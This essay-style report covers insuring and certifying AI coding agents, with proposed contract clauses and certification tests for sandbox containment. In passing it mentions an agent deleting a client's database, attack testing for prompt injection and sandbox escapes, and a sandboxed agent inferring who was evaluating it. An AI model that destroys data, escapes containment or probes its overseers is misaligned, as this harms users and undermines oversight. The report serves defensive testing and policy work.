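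Insurers can't simply reuse the old questions for AI agents. Multi-factor authentication stops strangers from logging in, but a coding agent usually starts work with the developer already logged in. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, reports that standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. The figure comes from coverage of Erin Kenneally, whose company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk and therefore has a commercial interest in showing that the usual evidence is inadequate.

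### Exclusions and new policies

Many insurers have responded by declining to cover AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for general liability policies. According to the law firm Fenwick, the exclusion removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that insurers had asked for a way to deal with the risk.

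This exclusion may not matter much to the web agency whose agent deleted a shop's database. The standard general liability form has long not counted electronic data as tangible property, so it probably wouldn't have covered the lost records anyway. The agency would instead try its errors-and-omissions policy, which covers mistakes in professional work. But Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that exclusions are becoming more common in those policies too.

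Cyber insurance might help, depending on the policy's wording. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that insurers spent years defining a hack and deciding when to pay for one, and that AI agents raise new questions. An agent that deletes a database with a valid key may not look like a hacker. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) suggests that cyber or property policies may cover some business interruptions that involve AI.

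It isn't clear how many customers have lost cover. In July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that more insurers were filing AI exclusions with regulators, but that it might take some time to learn how widely insurers would use them.

An insurer that excludes agents from coverage has no reason to ask whether they run in a sandbox, so exclusions remove a source of pressure on vendors. Customers might demand safer tools if they knew they were uninsured, but Hinton's article suggests that most companies don't know.

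A few firms are selling cover instead. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from malfunctioning AI tools through a start-up called Armilla, and other insurers are tying cover to certificates such as AIUC-1. *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (Insurance Business, October 2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk. Harbor would lose money if its safeguards were bad, which makes its claims about them more believable than most. But the $10 million it raised would cover only 20 losses as large as the online shop's.

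### Why agents are hard to price

An insurer normally sets premiums from past claims. A traditional actuarial rule calls for about 1,082 claims before an insurer relies entirely on its own accident rate. That many claims gives it a 90% chance of being within 5% of the true rate, if the accidents are independent. If one developer in 500 has an accident each year, the insurer needs a year of data on about 541,000 developers. If the rate is one in 50,000, it needs a year of data on about 54 million.

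By the time an insurer had the data, vendors would have replaced the models and changed the defaults. Accidents may not be independent either. Thousands of customers use the same few tools, so one bad update could cause claims from many of them in the same week.

Even a single insurance claim can be hard to understand. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for actuaries, Li says this is because records of what agents did are thin and an agent may behave differently each time.

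Better logs would help with the records. Codex can already export users' requests, approval decisions, command results and blocked network connections. Copilot can send similar records to a system the employer chooses.

A sandbox makes an unpredictable agent easier to insure, because an insurer that knows what the agent can reach doesn't need to know what it will do. An agent confined to one backed-up project can destroy only a few days' work. An insurer could offer a modest fixed amount of cover on that basis long before it had 1,082 claims.

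### Clauses a buyer could use

One engineer could probably run most of these tests in a few days, using empty files, fake keys and a server the buyer owns, so a buyer doesn't need a $150,000 inspection to check the basics.

| The contract requires that | How to test it |
|---|---|
| 1. The sandbox is on after a normal installation | Install the tool on a clean computer for each operating system and check |
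| 2. The agent runs no commands if the sandbox can't start | Remove a component the sandbox needs, then request a harmless command |
| 3. Commands can't write outside the project without permission | Try to create an empty file in another folder |
| 4. Commands can't read stored keys without permission | Put a fake key in the usual place and try to read it |
| 5. Commands can't contact unapproved addresses | Try to reach the buyer's server, then look at the server's log |
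| 6. The agent's file tools and local add-on servers obey the same limits | Repeat the relevant tests through each of them |
| 7. Users can't turn the sandbox off if an administrator forbids it | Try every documented off switch |
| 8. The tool logs commands, approvals and blocked actions | Reconstruct these tests from the log |
| 9. The vendor fixes reported flaws in the boundary within 90 days | Compare the dates of reports and fixes |

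Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* advises administrators to check what ran, not only what the agent said. An agent might refuse to read the fake key because the request looks suspicious, and that refusal would not test the sandbox. To avoid this, the engineer can put the attempts in an ordinary test program and ask the agent to run it. The buyer should repeat the tests after major updates, and the contract should let the buyer stop paying or leave without penalty if the tool fails.

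Going by the vendors' manuals, none of the three leading tools would clearly pass on native Windows. Claude Code has no sandbox there. Copilot's list of approved addresses restricts only programs that follow it. As of May 2026, an employer could block Codex's own file tools from reading a key on Windows, but shell commands could still read it. A buyer could accept the weaker version for a year if the vendor promised to fix it by a set date.

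The web agency is too small to negotiate these terms, though it could use the table to choose a tool. A large buyer could add a tenth clause requiring the vendor to give every customer the same defaults, including people on free plans. Most companies would see no reason to pay for that, but a bank that installs thousands of open-source packages might, because it depends on maintainers it has never met, and some of them use coding agents on the same laptops they use to publish their packages.

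## Certification and security labels

The web agency can't run nine tests on every tool it considers, but it could look for a certificate from an inspector who has run them. In principle, this addresses the problem that harms the market for used cars, where buyers can't judge quality before they buy. One competent inspection would serve every buyer, and a vendor with a good sandbox would get credit for it.

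### What makes a certificate informative

A certificate is evidence of quality only if good products get it more often than bad ones. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) shows this with a short probability calculation. Suppose half of all coding tools are well contained. If 90% of the good tools and 60% of the bad ones earn a certificate, a certified tool has a 60% chance of being good. If only 10% of the bad ones earn it, the chance is 90%.

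To get that result, the tester has to measure containment itself rather than something easier to check, such as whether the vendor has a written policy. The certificate also has to cost a careless vendor more than a careful one, as a bounty for flaws does, so a test that a careless vendor keeps failing works better than a flat application fee.

The certificate must then remain accurate as the vendor updates the product. If it ships 100 updates between tests, and each has a 1% chance of opening a hole in the sandbox, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

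Tying a certificate to one exact version can delay security fixes. NIST, the US standards institute, runs a program with Canada that validates encryption software. When a vendor fixes a flaw, the new version may need validation, so customers who must use validated software can be stuck with the flaw while they wait.

### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, and many governments accept each other's certificates under it. Traditionally, the vendor wrote a document specifying which parts of the product the evaluators would examine, in what configuration and against which threats. The vendor then chose and paid a licensed laboratory, so a laboratory with a reputation for being difficult could expect less business.

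Windows 2000 earned a security certificate in October 2002 at a fairly high level. But the levels describe how thoroughly the evaluators examined a product, and Microsoft's evaluation assumed well-managed users who were not hostile. The certificate was accurate, but few customers were asking how secure Windows was under those assumptions. In August 2003 the Blaster worm infected Windows 2000 machines across the internet.

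A coding-tool vendor could do the same by having its sandbox evaluated only on macOS, with every optional protection turned on and no add-on servers installed. Moore and Anderson complain that companies have repeatedly gamed schemes like Common Criteria. The American branch of Common Criteria has since given vendors less freedom by requiring products to meet a standard profile for their category, so two firewalls are at least evaluated against the same requirements.

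### Website trust seals

In the early 2000s, websites could buy a seal from organizations such as TRUSTe as a sign to visitors that the site was trustworthy. Edelman checked about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

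| Seal | Certified sites in the sample | Untrustworthy among certified sites | Untrustworthy among all other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Edelman found that a site with a TRUSTe seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without one. The result held when he controlled for popularity and compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. He sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which is a reason for some caution, but the gap is large.

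TRUSTe's rules mostly concerned privacy policies and did not restrict junk mail or bundled spyware, so a site could follow them and still treat visitors badly. TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' descriptions of themselves, and the sites it certified paid it up to $7,999 a year. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change anything.

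TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every applicant that passed had to make changes first. That may well be true, but a site can rewrite its privacy policy and still offer downloads that contain spyware.

Untrustworthy sites also had more to gain from a seal than companies people already trusted. Anderson and Moore warn that even ordinary companies may shop around for the easiest certificate, which leads certifiers to compete by lowering their standards. Visitors were slow to notice that certified sites had become less trustworthy, because TRUSTe's first members were reputable and later ones could benefit from that reputation. Judged by their behavior at the time of the study, none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006.

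Annual rechecks of certified companies can help only if the certifier carries them out. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 of them between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000.

The Better Business Bureau vetted applicants for its BBBOnLine seal more strictly and in more detail. Three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the ordinary rate. That difference is too small to rule out chance, and it didn't hold up among sites with forms or downloads. The scheme struggled to stay in business, with few members and a backlog of applicants, and it eventually closed to new members while the laxer certifier grew.

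### Device labels in Singapore and the United States

In 2020, Singapore introduced security labels with four levels for home devices. At the first two, the manufacturer declares that it meets requirements such as unique passwords and secure development. At the third, an approved laboratory analyzes the software, and at the fourth it tries to break into the device. Wi-Fi routers must reach at least the first level to go on sale. The label is valid for as long as the manufacturer supports the device with updates, up to three years.

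The levels let a small company start cheaply and give a company with better security a higher level to aim for. Buyers can also see how much checking was done, as long as they know that two stars are based on the manufacturer's own claims. But there is no good public evidence on whether devices with more stars get hacked less often.

The US Cyber Trust Mark is even less tested. The Federal Communications Commission approved this voluntary label for wireless home devices in March 2024. Its best feature is a code that buyers can scan for information that a printed label can't keep current, such as how long the product will get updates. UL Solutions, the company chosen to run the program, withdrew in December 2025, before the label had reached shops.

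### Payment-card standards

Standards for shop card terminals were more ambitious and specified a minimum cost for various kinds of technical compromise (Anderson and Moore). A buyer can compare that minimum with the amount a thief could steal through the terminal. If breaking in costs more, the terminal is good enough.

In practice, the testing sometimes fell short. In 2008, Cambridge researchers including Anderson showed that they could tap card details and PINs from two certified terminals common in Britain, in one case with a paperclip. The banking industry had described the terminals as evaluated under Common Criteria, but the British body that issued Common Criteria certificates hadn't certified them, and the evaluation reports were secret.

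Companies that handle card data must also meet PCI DSS, a standard for protecting it. Card networks can fine the banks of companies that don't comply, so the standard has more force than a voluntary seal. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and within about three months thieves had stolen 40 million card numbers from it. Defenders of PCI DSS often argue that a breached company can't have been fully compliant on the day of the breach. That may be right, but this argument makes the standard impossible to discredit and doesn't help a buyer who relied on the certificate.

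### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act makes basic security a condition of selling digital products in the EU. It entered into force in December 2024 and will apply in full from December 11, 2027. The European Commission published guidance on its scope on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?*

The Act almost certainly covers coding tools that developers install on their own computers. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, explains that it applies to software supplied for users to run on their own systems, but usually not to software that runs remotely. Claude Code on a laptop is probably covered, and a purely web-based coding agent probably isn't. This coverage fits the problem fairly well, since vendors already contain agents more firmly on their own servers. An agent that volunteers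 give away without making money from it is exempt, but a free one that supports a paid service, as Codex does, probably isn't.

The Act requires products to have a "secure by default configuration", unless the maker of a tailor-made product agrees otherwise with a business customer. It doesn't define this as a sandbox. The vendor assesses its own product's risks and decides how the requirement applies. Anthropic could argue that its permission classifier is a secure default, and an inspector could reply that several rivals ship with a sandbox turned on. The inspector's argument seems stronger, but the Act's wording doesn't settle the question.

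European technical standards could settle what the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) requires, because a product that follows them is presumed to comply, but they are running late. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed moving that year's drafting deadlines back by two months, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026).

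CMS describes three tiers of products. For most products, the manufacturer does its own assessment, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which signals compliance with EU rules. Products listed as important face stricter procedures, and the more sensitive of these need an outside assessor. Critical products may need a European certificate. Coding agents aren't on the lists, so vendors can assess their own agents. Container systems and the software that runs virtual machines are listed among the products that need an outside assessor. A company selling a separate container for an agent could therefore need an outside assessment when the agent's vendor doesn't, even if the agent comes with its own sandbox.

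Self-assessment here is riskier for a careless vendor than it was for a website with a seal, because authorities can demand the technical file, order a product off the market and impose fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. But buyers cannot use the CE mark to tell a careful product from a careless one, because both carry it.

One part of the Act already applies. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents through an EU platform, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026). itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) lists deadlines of 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for the main notification and 14 days for a final report. For an exploited vulnerability, the 14 days start when a fix is available.

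The tampered Amazon Q release would probably count as a severe incident today. Vendors wouldn't have to report the sandbox flaws that Pillar disclosed in July 2026 unless somebody was exploiting them, nor would they have to report an agent deleting a database by mistake if no security flaw was involved. The reports go to national cybersecurity teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Vendors must also warn affected users, but the public doesn't get the table of incidents for each tool that a buyer would most like to see.

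Later changes have not altered these dates. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* lists a provision, applicable since August 2, 2026, that coordinates the Act with the EU AI Act's cybersecurity rules. The Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2026) shows that a July correction concerned only the German text.

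### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a private certificate for AI agents, launched in 2025 by the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It combines an audit with test attacks on the product. The certificate lasts a year, and testers must retest the product at least every three months to keep it valid.

Lovable (2026), which builds web applications from users' descriptions, announced in July that it was the first coding agent platform to earn the AIUC-1 certificate. Its announcement lists sandboxed execution among the subjects covered. Cursor has since earned the certificate too. Moras reports in *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability* that the evaluators put Cursor's agents through several thousand scenarios and tested its rules, hooks and permission classifier in a typical corporate configuration. Moras doesn't mention the sandbox. A freelancer's default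 settings may also differ from a large company's.

CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists 49 AIUC-1 controls. Five require testing by outsiders every three months, and one of those five covers agents that take unauthorized actions or reach restricted information. Many of the other controls require a plan, a policy or a record.

A separate control, as worded by the AI testing company LatticeFlow, requires safeguards that keep an agent's access and actions consistent with its declared objectives. A vendor might satisfy it with a sandbox or a classifier. Evaluators use the attacks to look for problems such as prompt injection, data leakage and unsafe tool calls, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. If the model resists every attack, the evaluators learn little about the safeguards around it, as happened in the Trajectory Labs test of Claude Code.

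In May 2026, OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogs software security risks, published the paper *AIUC-1*, which identifies runtime containment as one of eight areas where the AIUC-1 standard may need new or stronger requirements. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so it may already have filled some of this gap.

AIUC-1's business model has the same weakness as Common Criteria. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the vendor picks the auditor and decides which agent to certify, and that the standard doesn't define "agent". AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance to certified companies. It also helps applicants fix gaps before the tests.

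The insurance could give AIUC a reason to certify carefully, since a bad agent would cost it money in claims. The Next Web's *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s* reports that customers of certified agents are covered for the failures the standard is meant to prevent. This is an advantage over TRUSTe, which told users not to rely on its seals. But if certifying a weak agent brings in $50,000 in fees and adds $20,000 in expected claims, AIUC still makes money. The incentive is even weaker when an agent harms third parties whose losses the policy doesn't cover.

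### NIST's work on agents

Zeltser notes that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its draft profile on AI and cybersecurity are both guidance, and that companies can't be certified against the framework. In 2025 NIST began adapting its catalog of government security controls to AI systems, including agents, and in early 2026 it started an initiative on standards for agents.

This work could give certifiers, insurers and regulators the common definition of a sandbox they all need. Vendors have an obvious interest in writing their own definitions. But someone still has to turn a control that calls for isolation into a test that a particular version of Codex or Claude Code can fail.

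### A test of containment

A useful certification test would examine the tool as shipped to ordinary customers and measure how well the sandbox contains the agent, separately from how well the model behaves. It would also measure how much legitimate work the sandbox blocks.

| What to measure | How to report it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden writes, key reads and connections, attempted by an ordinary program | Share blocked on each operating system | Every release |
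| What happens when the sandbox can't start | The tool refuses to run commands, or runs them anyway | Every release |
| Resistance to hired attackers | Hours until the first escape, or no escape within the limit | Every quarter |
| Common development tasks | Share completed without an exception | Every quarter |
| Actual use | Share of sessions with the sandbox on | Every quarter |

The tester should check which exceptions a tool allows as well as what it blocks. NVIDIA advises requiring a new approval each time an action would break the isolation, since one approval isn't adequate for many later actions. That may be too strict for routine downloads, but a tester can at least report how long each approval lasts and how much it permits.

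Certification tests should examine what an agent can read as closely as what it can write. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that, despite the precautions, the agent worked out the organization's name and inferred who was operating it. A test that only planted fake keys would not have detected this.

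A program can run the first two checks, so they could cover every update at little cost and catch the most embarrassing failures within hours instead of months. They can't find a flaw that nobody thought to check for, so the test also needs people who try to break out of the containment.

Adding more attackers doesn't always improve a certification test. Suppose one team has a 70% chance of escaping from a bad sandbox and a 10% chance of escaping from a good one, and that a sandbox fails the test if any team escapes.

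| Independent teams | Bad sandbox fails | Good sandbox fails | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| 2 | 91% | 19% | 72 points |
| 4 | 99% | 34% | 65 points |

All three versions exceed the 53-point difference that made honest containment profitable in the earlier example, and the version with two teams works best. With four teams, too many good sandboxes fail. Reporting how long an escape took and how quickly the vendor fixed it would give more information than a pass-or-fail result.

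Vendors would tune their products to any fixed test. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and reduced its emissions until the test ended. Testers should therefore buy the tools anonymously and not disclose some of the checks before running them.

### Who should pay for it

A vendor that chooses and pays its tester will tend to get a lenient one. If buyers pay for the testing, each would rather wait for another buyer to do it. Vendors should pay into a common pool, and an independent body should assign laboratories at random and pay them a fixed fee from the pool.

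There is some evidence that this works. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund, and had second teams check some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less. Sandboxes are harder to measure than pollution, but an auditor chosen and paid by a software vendor has much the same incentive to report favorably.

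At the earlier figure of $150,000 per thorough test, four tests a year would cost $600,000 per tool. For a vendor with a million users paying $20 a month, that is 60 cents per user a year, or 0.25% of revenue. For a vendor with 2,000 users, it is $300 per user, more than the $240 annual subscription. Small vendors could build on a sandbox that has already passed and undergo only the automatic checks, as long as the label makes the difference clear.

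A vendor with a weak sandbox has no reason to volunteer for testing, but testers can run the automatic checks without its consent, just as consumer magazines test washing machines without asking the manufacturer. The checks require little more than a subscription to the tool and a few clean computers.
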